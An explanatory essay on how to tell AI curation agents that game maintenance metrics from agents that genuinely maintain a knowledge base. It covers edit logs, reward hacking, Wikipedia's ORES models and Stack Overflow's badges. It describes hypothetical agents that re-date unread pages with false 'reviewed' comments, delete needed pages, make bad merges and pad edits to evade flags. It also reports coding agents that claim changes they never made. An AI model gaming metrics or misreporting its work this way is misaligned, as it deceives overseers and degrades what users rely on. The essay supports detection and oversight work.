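# Telling metric gaming apart from genuine knowledge-base housekeeping

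## Knowledge-base housekeeping, its metrics and two meanings of gaming

A knowledge base is a shared collection of pages that people or AI systems consult for answers, such as a support desk's troubleshooting guides, a personnel department's leave rules, or an engineering team's instructions for restoring a crashed server. The pages go out of date, and companies have begun to give the job of maintaining them to AI agents. Managers usually want a metric for this upkeep, such as the share of pages reviewed in the last 180 days. An agent working toward such a metric can raise it by keeping the pages accurate or by other means. The two are hard to tell apart because the edits often look identical.

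### Why pages decay

Many employees and customers now put their questions to an assistant built on a large language model (LLM, the kind of program behind chatbots) instead of opening the pages themselves. The assistant looks up passages in the knowledge base and writes an answer from them. Masoero (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argues that this makes old pages more harmful, because the assistant presents stale text as authoritative. Masoero works at Amazon and describes a group of agents that maintain the documentation of a large service for A/B testing (trying out two versions of a product on different users).

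A page can fail even when every sentence in it is true. In one of Masoero's cases, a user reported that a long-running analysis job had disappeared. The agent read the documentation and offered two plausible but wrong explanations. A human engineer knew that a scheduled patch had reset the machine and that the restarted job had then hit a time limit that no page mentioned. Other failures are harder to notice. If an engineer changes the code and nobody asks about the changed part, the page no longer matches the product, and nobody finds out until somebody acts on it.

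Duplicate pages cause a different problem. Two pages on the same subject diverge over time, and an assistant uses whichever better matches the wording of the question, so rephrasing a question can change the answer. Guru's *Best practices*, a help page from a company that sells knowledge-base software, recommends combining such pages into one authoritative source.

People are bad at keeping up with this work. In *LLM Wiki*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) says that people abandon wikis because the burden of maintaining them grows faster than their value. Guru's *What is Verification?* claims that manual review typically reaches 8 to 12% of an organisation's content, but it gives no source for the figure, and Guru sells an alternative to manual review.

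### What curation agents do today

Housekeeping means edits that keep existing knowledge correct, easy to find and free of clutter, rather than edits that add new subjects. A curation agent is an AI system that makes housekeeping edits.

Karpathy's note, published in April 2026, prompted many imitations. It describes three layers: source documents that the model reads but never changes, a wiki of linked text files that the model writes, and a document of rules for writing the wiki. When the owner adds a source, the model summarises it and revises the related pages, perhaps 10 to 15. Now and then the owner asks for a "lint" pass (a programmer's word for an automatic check), in which the model looks for contradictions, claims that newer sources have made outdated, and pages that no other page links to. Karpathy suggests the same arrangement for company teams, with chat threads and meeting transcripts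 as sources and "possibly" humans reviewing the updates.

The note is a sketch, and published tests of the idea are still small. Wen and Ku (2026), in *Knowledge Compounding*, ran a working version on four queries. They let only one agent write to the wiki so that concurrent agents could not contaminate it. *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026) studies a larger, though personal, collection of 709 pages that an LLM maintains continuously.

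Designers disagree about how to handle stale claims. *Beyond Memory* (Moreira and Sweet, 2026) presents a template from the University of Notre Dame in which agents add and amend pages but by convention never delete them, so withdrawn claims stay visible. Moreira and Sweet contrast it with another public version of Karpathy's idea that overwrites stale claims. Their template also keeps an edit log that records the page, time, operation and comment for each change, along with the human and the agent involved. Agents must also back any number they file with real program output. This rule was prompted by a two-author project in which two experiments were reported as covering all 20 questions, but a later audit found evidence-based answers for only 14 and 12. After a fix, the figure was 18 for both. Moreira and Sweet treat the inflated counts as projections filed as measured facts, a failure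 that can occur without any intent to deceive.

Company systems vary in how much they leave to the agent. In Masoero's, a human approves every fix before it goes live. *Absorbing Complexity* (2026) describes a knowledge system for financial agents with a recurring "maintenance tick," in which the program sweeps for stale entries, checks which ones to merge, carries out low-risk fixes by itself and queues high-impact changes for human review. The pipeline in *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) works earlier, on material about to enter the store. Its agents can merge related pieces, split dense ones, rewrite them, or drop them. In *Reimagining Enterprise RAG for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a full curation agent that flags stale items is still planned, and only a limited form is in use.

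Guru's agent can change a page's verification status without editing its text. Guru calls its pages cards and records who last verified each one, when, and how often it must be verified again. According to Guru's *Setting up Knowledge Agent Quality*, an agent goes through the content every night and marks it verified or unverified by rules that the customer can edit. One default rule verifies a document that received more than five thumbs-up in answers over the past month. Another verifies a card if it was used in an answer to someone from the group responsible for verifying it, and that person gave a thumbs-up or no feedback. Guru's example of a rule customers might add is to verify any card with more than five views in a month.

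Under that last rule, nobody checks whether the card is accurate, so a popular card with a wrong phone number would pass. Guru also offers rules in which an AI analyses the content, and its log records the reason for each decision and a confidence level. But automatic verification is on by default and automatic withdrawal is off, so unless a customer changes the settings, the nightly agent can grant the mark but not remove it.

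### Four operations and the numbers they move

A fictional software company has a knowledge base of 2,000 pages. It puts a curation agent in charge and scores the agent monthly on four maintenance metrics, numbers meant to track upkeep: the share of pages reviewed within 180 days, the number of duplicates, the mean page length, and the number of flags closed. A flag is a note from a reader or a program that something on a page is wrong.

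The agent has four operations at its disposal.

| Operation | What the agent does | Metric it moves | When it is real upkeep | When it only moves the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | Turns two or more pages into one | Duplicates fall | Two copies of one setup guide had drifted apart | The two guides covered different versions of the product |
| Summarising | Replaces a text with a shorter one | Mean page length falls | Old meeting notes buried the instructions | The lost text held an exception that customers need |
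| Deleting | Removes a page | Flags on the page close; the share reviewed rises if the page was overdue | The product no longer exists | The page was the only one on its subject |
| Re-dating | Sets the review date to today, with or without a change to the text | Share reviewed within 180 days rises | The agent checked the page and it still held | The agent never opened the page |

The agent can raise the share of pages with a recent review date by the same amount whether or not it reviews any pages. Suppose 1,200 of the 2,000 pages, or 60%, have a review date within the last 180 days. If the agent reads 400 overdue pages, corrects any errors and dates them, the share rises to 1,600 out of 2,000, or 80%. The share also reaches 80% if the agent puts today's date on the same 400 pages without reading them, or if it deletes 500 overdue pages, leaving 1,200 out of 1,500. Guru's software offers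 something similar to the deletion route. It queues cards that are both unverified and unused for archiving, and Guru advertises that clearing the queue helps the customer "maintain a high trust score". Archiving them will often be sensible because unused pages tend to be clutter, but a page on what to do in a data breach is worth keeping even if it goes unused in most months.

The other metrics are no harder to game. If a program detects duplicate pages by their similar wording, an agent can avoid detection by rewording one page and keeping both. Splitting a long page in two lowers the mean page length without removing any text.

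Masoero's deployment illustrates how little a count of closed flags conveys. Over 43 days, the agents processed 499 support tickets and found 92 gaps in the documentation. The tracker lists all 92 as fixed, most of them in a single batch at the end of the period, but only 7 can be matched by tag to a saved change in the documentation's history. This doesn't show gaming, since people forget tags and commonly finish a backlog in one go. But a manager who saw only that all 92 gaps were closed would not know how many pages had improved.

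### The advice against activity targets

Support departments had this problem long before they had agents. Many of them follow Knowledge-Centered Service (KCS), a method in which support staff write and correct articles while solving customers' problems. The Consortium for Service Innovation, which maintains the method, separates activities, such as creating, modifying or linking an article, from outcomes, such as articles that their audience can find and use. Its Practices Guide says that "goals placed on activities will corrupt the knowledge base."

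The sentence comes from *Technique 7.3*, a chapter of the Consortium for Service Innovation's guide. The chapter gives the example of requiring every worker to create ten articles a month. Workers will produce the ten articles, often in the last few days of the month and with contents like "fixed customer problem", and readers will then have to wade through them. The chapter also offers a rough test, which is that a measure that is easy to take and easy to manipulate is probably an activity and should not have a goal. By this test, all four metrics at the fictional company are probably activities.

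The Consortium still wants managers to watch trends in activity, because they reveal how people work, but warns that setting goals for activity destroys this information. In its example, two employees, Hector and Kim, both look excellent when judged by the share of cases they link to an article. But Kim mostly links to articles she has just written herself, which her colleagues seldom use and many of which are duplicates. She scores 75.3% on a checklist of content standards, compared with Hector's 98%. Even so, the Consortium allows that Kim's pattern of creating many articles and reusing few might be a very good contribution if she is supporting a new product, for which few articles exist yet.

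The Consortium says it has seen organisations set such goals and ruin their knowledge bases, but it gives no counts and no comparison with organisations that set none, and its experience here is with people. Price's *Is Target Practice Corrupting your Knowledge Base?*, a set of slides for service managers, also lists the numbers of articles created and modified as targets to avoid, but it refers the audience back to KCS, so it doesn't independently confirm the warning. The Consortium has since revised the method in light of AI tools and renamed it, as its *What's New in Knowledge-Centered Success?* explains, but its *Technique 7.1*, from the new guide, keeps the sentence about corruption word for word.

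The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) describe it as the observation that optimising a proxy, a measure that stands in for what one wants, tends to produce perverse results. They note that others attribute it to a 1975 work by Goodhart.

### Gaming by motive and gaming by effect

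The Consortium's example combines two complaints, that the workers wrote the articles to meet the goal and that the articles were worthless. Both are true in the example, but one can be true without the other, and "metric gaming" can refer to either.

An edit is gaming by motive if the agent makes it for the sake of the score. It is gaming by effect if the score rises but the knowledge does not get better, for whatever reason. An edit can be gaming in both senses, only the first, only the second, or neither. The examples of these four cases all come from the fictional company, and the score rises in each.

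| | The knowledge gets better | The knowledge does not get better |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent edits for the score** | It hunts for duplicates only because the company counts them, and turns two copies of a setup guide into one correct page. *Gaming by motive only.* | It puts today's date on 400 pages it has not opened. *Gaming in both senses.* |
| **The agent edits to keep the pages right** | It reads the refund page, corrects a deadline that has changed, and dates the page. *Gaming in neither sense.* | It merges two guides to spare readers confusion, and loses a step that only the older product needs. *Gaming by effect only.* |

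Many people would call the bottom-right case a mistake rather than gaming, which is a fair point about English usage. The effect definition is still practical, because a customer who follows the merged guide on the older product is stuck whatever the agent's motive, and someone can check the guide against the product without knowing that motive. The motive definition helps with prediction. An agent that merges pages well because merging raises its score will presumably merge badly as soon as bad merges raise it just as much, whereas an agent that made an honest mistake needs better instructions or a second reader. It is hard to tell which agent one has, because the edit log can record the same merge in all four cases, and it is not obvious what it means for an AI system to act for the sake of a score.

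Honest work also leaves knowledge worse more often than one might expect. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) studied agents that repeatedly consolidate their own notes from past tasks. It tested seven published memory systems with two language models in three simulated environments, and every system's performance fell from its peak in at least one setting. In a further test, four models could freely inspect, revise and delete their notes. All four at first did better than with no notes, then peaked and declined. GLM 5.2 fell to the level it would have had without notes, and DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below that level.

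Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens (word fragments) changed accuracy by fewer than 4 points, so length alone was not the cause. An agent's notes to itself differ from a company's knowledge base, but the operations are much the same. Repeated rewriting can evidently do this damage without anyone trying to improve a metric, so a decline in quality is weak evidence about motive.

### Reward hacking, the formal version

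Computer scientists call a close relative of metric gaming "reward hacking". Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition, in the setting of reinforcement learning, where a program learns by collecting numerical rewards. A policy, written π, is a complete rule for how the program behaves. J₁(π) is the total reward that policy can expect under one reward function, and J₂(π) the total under another. The two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

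J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If J₁ is the score and J₂ is the true value, switching from π to π′ raises the score and lowers the value. The definition doesn't involve motive, so it belongs with gaming by effect.

The formal definition is also stricter than the effect definition above, because it requires the true value to go down. The paper's example is a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If the score counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns 1 point and leaves one room clean, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen earns nothing and leaves two clean. The score and the true value rank these two options in opposite orders, so the pair of score and value is hackable. If the score counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable. The robot can still raise its score from 0 to 1 by cleaning only the attic instead of only the kitchen, even though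 the number of clean rooms stays the same. That switch counts as gaming under the effect definition but not under the formal one.

In the fictional company, whether the definition's inequality holds depends on what the agent is compared with. An agent that re-dates 400 unread pages scores higher than one that does nothing, but the text of the pages is the same, so the inequality fails (leaving aside readers misled by the fresh dates). The inequality holds when the comparison is with an agent that spends the month reading and correcting 50 pages, because the re-dating agent scores higher but adds less value.

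The paper's main result is that when every possible policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, a score and a true value are unhackable only in trivial cases, such as a score that never varies. With a finite list of policies, useful exceptions always exist. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is conservative, since a metric counts as hackable if the score and the true value rank just one pair of policies in opposite order, even if no agent would ever find that pair. We therefore learn almost nothing about whether a particular agent has hacked "share of pages reviewed" by showing that the metric is hackable.

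*Correlated Proxies* (2024) comes closer to judging actual conduct by fixing the comparison in advance. It compares a policy with a base policy, which serves as the reference for behavior. In its driving example, the base policy is how people typically drive, and a policy that pursues the proxy counts as reward hacking if it earns a lower true reward than they do, so this too is a definition by effect. For a knowledge base, the obvious reference is the human editors who did the job before the agent. The choice of reference matters more here than it would for a house or a road, because pages lose value when nobody touches them. An agent that re-dates every page and corrects nothing may look harmless compared with last month's pages, but it looks much worse compared with the editors it replaced.

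## What a single log entry can and cannot show

A manager who suspects a curation agent of gaming its metrics will probably check the edit log first. An entry usually includes the page, the time, the account that made the edit, the operation, the page's size before and after, and a comment. Some logs also mark minor edits. Many systems keep the page's old text as well, so people can compare versions, but that is a separate task from reading the log.

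*Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the record of an edit that somebody without an account made to the article on balaclavas in July 2022. The record includes the article's title, the time to the second, the editor's network address, the growth of the page (45 bytes, or roughly 45 letters) and the comment "grammar". The editor had added a sentence telling readers that a balaclava spares other people the sight of their ugly faces, but these fields would fit a small correction just as well. The researchers' copy also includes the added sentence, which they had to extract from the page itself, and a note that somebody later undid the edit, which nobody could have known when the edit came in.

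### Four entries with two histories each

The fictional company's log for one week in March has these four entries, all from the curation agent's account. The company's software logs a batch of identical operations as one entry.

| Time | Operation | Pages | Size | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 10:12 | Merge | "VPN setup" and "Connecting by VPN" | 2 pages to 1 | Combined duplicate pages |
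| 4 March, 14:40 | Summarise | "Expense policy" | 3,400 words to 600 | Shortened for readability |
| 5 March, 16:05 | Delete | 120 pages | 120 pages to 0 | No views in 12 months |
| 6 March, 04:50 | Re-date | 300 pages | No change in text | Reviewed overnight, still correct |

In the honest history of the merge, two offices had each written a page about the same VPN program, which employees use to reach the company's systems from home. One page still gave the address of a server that the company had switched off. The agent tested both addresses and kept the one that worked. In the gaming history, one page was for employees and the other was for outside contractors, who log in through a different server. The agent wanted to lower the duplicate count in its score, so it picked the pair for their similar titles and kept only the employees' text.

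The agent may have shortened the expense policy by cutting 2,800 words of old mileage rates and a copy of a form that has its own page, then checked that every current limit survived. Or it may have chosen the policy because cutting the longest page is the quickest way to lower the mean page length, and kept only the first 600 words. In that case, it deleted a rule further down the page that expensive trips need approval in advance.

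The 120 deleted pages may all have described a product that the company stopped selling two years ago, and the agent may have confirmed this against the product list. Alternatively, the agent may have deleted overdue pages on various subjects because doing so raises the share of pages reviewed. Those pages could have included one that explained how to restore the payroll system from a backup, which nobody had needed to do that year.

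Three hundred reviews in one night would look bad for a human editor, who would have had about a minute and a half for each page, but a program can easily read that much. The log doesn't record whether the agent read the pages, so in both histories it shows the same 300 dates submitted together at 04:50. In the honest history, the agent had spent the night comparing the pages with current product settings and personnel records and found nothing to correct, while in the gaming history it hadn't opened a page.

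The gaming histories are gaming in both senses, though a well-meaning agent could do the same harm, for instance by not noticing that contractors use another server. To tell the histories apart, a reviewer needs evidence from outside the log entry. For the merge and the summary, that evidence is the wording before and after the edit; for the review dates, it is the facts; and for the deletions, it is what readers later needed.

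### Why the entry leaves the odds unchanged

The argument about motive has three premises.

1. The log records actions.
2. An agent working for the score and an agent working to keep the pages right can take the same action.
3. If both kinds of agent take that action equally often, then seeing it in the log does not change the odds that the agent was working for the score.

The first premise is close to a definition, and the four pairs of histories support the second. The third is a case of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence:

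odds after the entry = odds before × P(entry | gaming) / P(entry | not gaming)

P(entry | gaming) is the probability of such an entry when the agent is gaming. Suppose the manager thinks that 1 edit in 20 is gaming by motive, which is odds of 1 to 19. If merges of two pages with similar titles make up 10% of both gaming edits and honest edits, the fraction P(entry | gaming) / P(entry | honest) is 1, and seeing such a merge leaves the odds at 1 to 19. If they make up 40% of gaming edits and 10% of honest edits, the fraction is 4, and the odds rise to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%.

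The closer the rates at which honest and gaming agents produce a log entry, the less a manager can infer from it about motive. An entry can still be evidence of gaming even if an honest agent could have made the same edit, since an honest agent could do almost anything once.

A single log entry also doesn't establish whether an edit improved the knowledge base. That depends on whether the page's claims are true and whether readers can find and use what they need, and the log records neither. If an agent changes a refund deadline from 30 days to 14, the entry is the same whether the company's real deadline is 14 days or 30. Comparing the old and new text doesn't settle the question either, because it shows both numbers but not which is correct. If helpful and harmful edits produce such an entry equally often, seeing one doesn't change the odds that the edit helped.

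### Comments and minor-edit marks are the editor's word

In a log entry, the software fills in the page, time, account and size, while the editor writes the comment and chooses whether to mark the edit as minor. The comment is meant to explain the edit, but both it and the minor-edit mark are claims made by the editor under suspicion. The same is true of the reason and confidence level that Guru's log records for each verification decision its agent makes.

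Even editors with nothing to hide write poor comments. For *Edisum* (Šakota, Johnson and colleagues, 2024), two of the researchers each judged the comments on 100 random edits to English Wikipedia by editors with different levels of experience. In each range below, the lower figure is the share of comments that both judges marked, and the upper figure is the share that at least one marked. Between 75% and 86% of the comments described what the editor had changed, but only 26% to 46% gave a reason. The judges marked 23% to 46% as misleading, generally because the comment was too vague or mentioned only part of the edit.

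The study also tested whether a language model could work out the missing information from the changed text alone. The model could describe what had changed in 96% to 99% of the edits, but it could explain why the editor had made the change in only 8% to 28%. The sample is small, and the judges often disagreed about the reasons. Still, this is the nearest thing to a direct measurement of the second premise, and the model had the full text of the change, which contains far more information than a log entry.

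A false comment is also weak evidence of motive. Wikipedia's mobile app offers buttons with ready-made comments such as "Fixed typo". According to Wikipedia's information page on canned edit summaries, people tap these buttons because they are there, or because they believe they must choose one before saving. A large rewrite can therefore appear in the log as a typo fix. The page advises patrollers, the volunteers who check recent edits, not to assume an intention to mislead.

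An AI agent's description of its own work can also be wrong. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) studied 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. Pull requests are proposed changes to a program, each with a description for the people who decide whether to accept it. An automatic score flagged 406 of the descriptions (1.7%) as clearly inconsistent with the change. The rate was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot and 0.4% for Devin, and it was higher for routine upkeep (4.0%) than for documentation (1.0%). The true rates may well be higher, because the score detected only 55% of the clear mismatches in a hand-labelled test sample.

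The researchers then sorted 432 full or partial mismatches by hand. In 45.4% of them, the agent claimed changes it had not made, and in 22.0% it left out significant ones. Some of this looks like unfinished work rather than deceit, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty changes and stock phrases about just getting started. Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the clearly mismatched requests, compared with 80.0% of the others, perhaps partly because they could see that the described code was missing. A manager can't check the comment on the 300 re-dated pages in this way. "Reviewed overnight, still correct" describes no change to the text, so the text would be the same whether the comment was true or the agent had read nothing.

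The minor-edit mark has the same weakness, because it records an editor's claim that a change is too slight to need others' attention but doesn't show that the claim is true. The mark is therefore useful to anyone who wants to avoid attention. MozillaWiki's *Minor edit*, a help page for the wiki of the organisation behind the Firefox browser, says that only logged-in editors may use the mark, because vandals could misuse it. Those editors can still mark a major change as minor, though the page calls this "poor etiquette", especially if the change deletes text.

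### Entries that look more like gaming

The best objection to the argument from premises is that some entries are surely more typical of gaming than others. An agent that games the share of pages reviewed will more often re-date a page without changing it than an honest agent will, because an honest agent sometimes finds an error. The company could write a rule to flag any edit that improves a metric without adding text.

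As an invented example, suppose 5% of 10,000 edits are gaming, and the rule flags 80% of those and 20% of the rest. The arithmetic is the same whether "gaming" is defined by motive or by effect.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Not gaming | 1,900 | 7,600 | 9,500 |
| Total | 2,300 | 7,700 | 10,000 |

The rule flags four-fifths of gaming edits and only one-fifth of honest ones, but honest edits are so much more common that just 400 of its 2,300 flags, or 17%, are correct. If the company treated every flag as proof of gaming, it would be wrong about five times in six.

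The flags are still somewhat useful. A flagged edit has a 17% chance of being gaming, compared with 5% for all edits and 1.3% for unflagged ones. A reviewer who checks the 2,300 flagged edits will come across 400 of the 500 gaming edits with less than a quarter of the work of checking every edit, but has to check them against something other than the log.

At this base rate, a flag is right more often than wrong only if the rule flags gaming edits at more than 19 times the rate of honest ones. A rule that caught 80% of gaming edits could then flag only about 4% of honest edits. If half of all edits were gaming, the original rule's flags would be right 80% of the time. The company needs to know how common gaming is before it can interpret a flag, but it can't learn this from the log alone, because someone would first have to establish which past edits were gaming. An agent that knows the rule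 can also avoid it easily by adding a harmless sentence to each page it re-dates. Finding out whether many entries together are more informative would require a different kind of evidence, about patterns of editing.

### Wikipedia's damaging and good-faith models

Wikipedia has long experience with flags of this kind. Halfaker and Geiger (2019) report in *ORES* that the English edition receives about 142,000 edits a day, all of which go live before anyone reviews them. The ORES service scored edits for patrollers using machine-learning models, which are programs that learn from labelled examples. One model estimated whether an edit was damaging and another whether the editor had made it in good faith, which is close to the distinction between effect and motive.

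After talking to patrollers, the designers asked separately whether an edit was damaging and whether it was made in good faith. Some damaging edits looked like vandalism, but others looked like mistakes by people who were trying to contribute, and patrollers wanted to respond to those people constructively. To get training examples, the designers built a labelling tool in which Wikipedia volunteers answered questions about individual edits. The tool hid all information about the editor to reduce prejudice against newcomers and people without accounts.

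Nobody asked the editors what they intended, so a "good faith" label is a volunteer's impression of their motive, formed from the edit alone. The model learned to predict those impressions, so its accuracy measures only how well it matches them.

The damage and motive scores picked out somewhat different edits. Wikimedia Phabricator's *status update june 3rd 2017* (2017), a post on the task tracker of the foundation that runs Wikipedia, reports that the team found a useful overlap, where combining the two scores could lead volunteers to well-meaning newcomers who had run into trouble. But *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (2019) used both models to compare people who edit through Tor (software that hides a user's network address) with other groups, and it shows a graph for only one model because the lines for the other were "extremely similar". At least for comparing groups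 of editors, the motive score added little to the damage score.

Halfaker and Geiger's accuracy figures are for the English damaging model. Volunteers had labelled 743 of 19,445 test edits as damaging, just under 4%. The model flagged 412 of these, or 55%, along with 713 of the 18,702 harmless edits. It flagged damaging edits at more than 14 times the rate of harmless ones, so it separated the two groups much better than the company's invented rule. Still, its reported precision, the share of flags that are right, was 34%, which means about two-thirds of its flags were wrong.

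Patrollers could tolerate that because they used the scores to decide which edits to review. With a more sensitive setting, they could skip 88% of edits and still catch about 75% of the damaging ones, even though only about one in five flagged edits was damaging. On Spanish Wikipedia, a volunteer instead wrote a bot, PatruBOT, that automatically undid every edit above a certain score. Confused editors complained to the ORES team that ORES did not like their edits. The Spanish volunteers audited the bot's decisions, agreed that it made too many mistakes, and had an administrator block it. Its successor undoes edits only at a higher score.

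Much of the models' success came from information that would not help with a curation agent. In one demonstration, Halfaker and Geiger scored the same edit twice, changing only whether its author had an account. Without an account, the estimated probability of damage rose from 6.1% to 8.8%. Trokhymovych and colleagues tested a crude rule which predicts that other editors will undo every edit by a person without an account and no other edits. It reached an AUC of 0.75. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad edit gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would give 0.5. At the fictional company, one agent makes all the edits, so the account field is the same for honest and gaming edits.

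The content of an edit also helps less here than on Wikipedia, where vandals write insults that honest editors almost never add to an article. An agent that games a metric has no reason to write insults. It performs the operations the metric counts, which an honest agent performs too.

Wikimedia has since moved its models from ORES to a newer service, Lift Wing. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Help migrate WikiLoop* offers Revert Risk models as replacements for the damaging and good-faith models, which continued to run on the new service. Revert Risk models estimate the chance that other editors will undo an edit, without estimating the editor's motive. Trokhymovych and colleagues built a model of this kind for 47 languages. Its AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.84 for ORES on the same test. When the researchers set it to catch 75% of the edits that people later undid, 28% of its flags were correct,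 compared with 22% for ORES.

It is not clear how far the replacement has gone. A February 2026 bug report on Wikimedia Phabricator describes a fault in "ORES/LiftWing infrastructure" that stopped the filtering of recent edits, and according to another ticket there, the foundation's public pages about its models are out of date. Around the time of the move, the feed of recent edits on Finnish Wikipedia began to mark practically every edit as "very likely bad faith", according to a third Phabricator report. Most of those edits were presumably not vandalism, which shows how little a bad-faith label can mean.

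### The rule on cosmetic edits

Wikipedia's policy on pointless edits by bots, or programs that edit automatically, does not depend on motive. A bot should not usually make a cosmetic change on its own, though it may include one in an edit that also makes a substantive change. This is because cosmetic edits fill page histories and lists of recent changes with entries that aren't worth the time to review. Pywikibot's *Source code for scripts.cosmetic_changes*, part of a toolkit for writing bots, warns anyone who runs its tidying script by itself that other users "might get angry".

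An edit is substantive under the policy if it changes what readers see or hear, how pages appear in category lists and search results, or how volunteers administer the encyclopedia. Repairing badly broken page code also counts. Everything else is typically cosmetic, and a bot needs formal approval to make any exception. A reviewer can apply most of these criteria by looking at the change itself, which is an advantage over a rule against bad motives.

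If a company adopted the rule for its curation agent, the agent could no longer inflate its edit count by moving spaces around, but it could still re-date 300 unread pages. The policy lists adding a date to a "citation needed" tag as a substantive edit, because volunteers use those dates to track their maintenance backlog. A review date has the same function in a company's knowledge base, so changing it would count as substantive even if the agent had never opened the page. The speed wouldn't attract attention either, since the policy's customary limit of twenty edits a minute would let a bot finish all 300 pages in fifteen minutes. Wikipedia also requires a bot's operator to get each task approved, usually after a short supervised trial. That gives people a chance to ask what the bot checks before it writes a date, which the log would not show.

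## What happens to editing when a metric is rewarded

An edit log also shows how an editor's habits change when a reward changes. If editors make far more small edits just before a bonus is due than at other times, the bonus probably caused some of them, though no single entry shows which. Researchers have studied such changes on two large websites for programmers and in English hospitals.

### How to estimate the edits a reward caused

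The log records how many edits people made under the reward, but not how many they would have made without it. Researchers estimate that number by looking at, for example, the same editors before the reward began or other editors who could not earn it. The reward's estimated effect is the difference between the recorded number and this estimate.

When a reward has a deadline, a single log can be used to compare edits made just before the deadline with earlier ones. Suppose the fictional company calculates its share of recently reviewed pages on the last day of each 30-day month. Its agent re-dates 20 pages a day for the first 25 days, then 100 a day for the last five.

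1. At the usual rate, the agent would have re-dated 100 pages in those five days.
2. It re-dated 500.
3. The excess is 400. Economists call such a pile-up near a deadline or threshold "bunching".
4. If the agent then re-dates nothing in the first five days of the next month, when 100 pages would be normal, it probably just did 100 of the 400 early. That leaves 300 extra.

The first step is the weak one, because it assumes that the end of the month would otherwise look like the rest of it.

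The method also works for edits that are just large enough to count. Suppose the score ignores edits of fewer than 50 characters. If most ten-character size bands contain about 30 edits but the band from 50 to 59 contains 130, the rule probably accounts for about 100 of them. If the agent padded smaller edits to reach the minimum, the band from 40 to 49 should contain unusually few edits.

### Stack Overflow's badges for editing

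On Stack Overflow, programmers answer each other's questions and may edit each other's answers. The site awards badges, which appear on a user's profile, for editing 80 posts (Strunk & White), 100 posts that had been inactive for six months (Archaeologist) or 500 posts (Copy Editor). The badges reward the number of edits, whatever their quality. Wang, Chen and Hassan (2018) examined 3,871,966 revisions to 2,377,692 answers, from August 2008 to March 2017, in *How Do Users Revise Answers on Technical Q&A Websites?*

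Badge-holders made a median of 1 revision on ordinary days when they edited. The median was 4 on the day they earned the Strunk & White badge, 10 for Copy Editor and 11 for Archaeologist. The effect size, Cliff's delta, was above 0.474, which the researchers class as large. Cliff's delta is the chance that a random badge day has more revisions than a random ordinary day, minus the chance that it has fewer.

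About a quarter of badge-holders made no revisions after earning their first revision badge. They may have lost interest after earning it, but the study doesn't report how many similar editors stop at a point where there is no badge to earn. People who earned a badge shortly before the data ended also had little time to edit again.

Wang and colleagues then compared days of light and heavy editing.

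| | Light editing | Heavy editing |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions that changed only text, not code | 35.5% (fewer than 10 revisions a day) | 82.5% (100 or more a day) |
| Median size of a revision | 147 characters (fewer than 10 a day) | 17 characters (100 or more a day) |
| Chance that somebody rolled the revision back | 0.2% (1 a day) | 1.2% (more than 50 a day) |

The increase in text-only edits may be smaller than it looks. Days with fewer than ten revisions supply more than 90% of the data, so the share for all revisions should be close to 35.5%, but the paper's appendix puts it at 69.5%.

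A rollback restores an earlier version of an answer. The researchers left out people who undid their own work. The risk of a rollback was six times as high on the heaviest days, but almost 99% of revisions on those days still stood. Many rollbacks were about taste. In a sample of 369, 30.2% involved unwanted formatting, compared with 17.4% for incorrect changes to code and 8.1% for incorrect changes to text. But a bad edit stays if nobody notices it, so the rollback rate doesn't measure how many edits were bad.

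The study links badges to busy days, and busy days to small edits and rollbacks. It doesn't test whether people make smaller or worse edits as they approach a badge. Small edits would dominate the busiest days even without badges, since few people have time for 100 long ones. Small edits can also be useful, as when somebody corrects the same misspelling in 100 answers.

Wang and colleagues suggest limiting how many edits a day count toward a badge, or counting only edits that nobody rolled back. Stack Overflow has tried a quality condition for other badges. According to its announcement *Editing is essential*, users earn them by editing a question and answering it within 12 hours, and the answer must score above zero. But that score measures the answer, so a pointless edit to the question still counts if the answer is good. In the same announcement, Stack Overflow dropped "too minor" as a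 ready-made reason to reject a suggested edit, partly so that reviewers would approve small but helpful edits more consistently.

### Why a badge day is busy anyway

Some of the increase on badge days would appear even if nobody cared about badges. An editor who each day has a 90% chance of making 1 edit and a 10% chance of making 11 averages 2 edits a day and makes 55% of those edits on 11-edit days, so the edit that earns the badge is more likely than not to fall on one of them. This editor's median is 1 edit on ordinary days and 11 on badge days, without any response to the badge.

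Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2020), in *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites*, prove the general result. "Steering" is the researchers' word for a badge's influence on behaviour. If a person's daily counts vary at random around a constant mean *m* with variance *v* (a measure of how much they vary), and the badge requires many actions, then

expected actions on the badge day = *m* + *v*/*m*.

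For the editor above, *m* is 2 and *v* is 9, which gives 6.5 edits.

Wang and colleagues make no allowance for this effect. They report that badge-holders averaged 3.0 revisions on the days they edited, with a variance of 27.0. With those numbers, the formula gives 3 + 27/3 = 12 revisions on a badge day, even without steering. The calculation is crude because the formula describes one person while the variance includes differences between people, and the study reports medians rather than means for badge days. Still, medians of 4 to 11 are not enough to show that the badges changed anyone's behaviour.

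To separate real steering from phantom steering, Hoernle and colleagues analysed the votes of 6,916 users for five weeks before and after they earned a badge for voting on 600 questions. They chose votes because voting earns no reputation points, the site's other reward. They compared three statistical models: one in which nobody responded to the badge, one in which everybody responded equally, and one in which people responded to different degrees. The model with different degrees of response was the best at predicting the behaviour of users whose data had not been used to fit the models.

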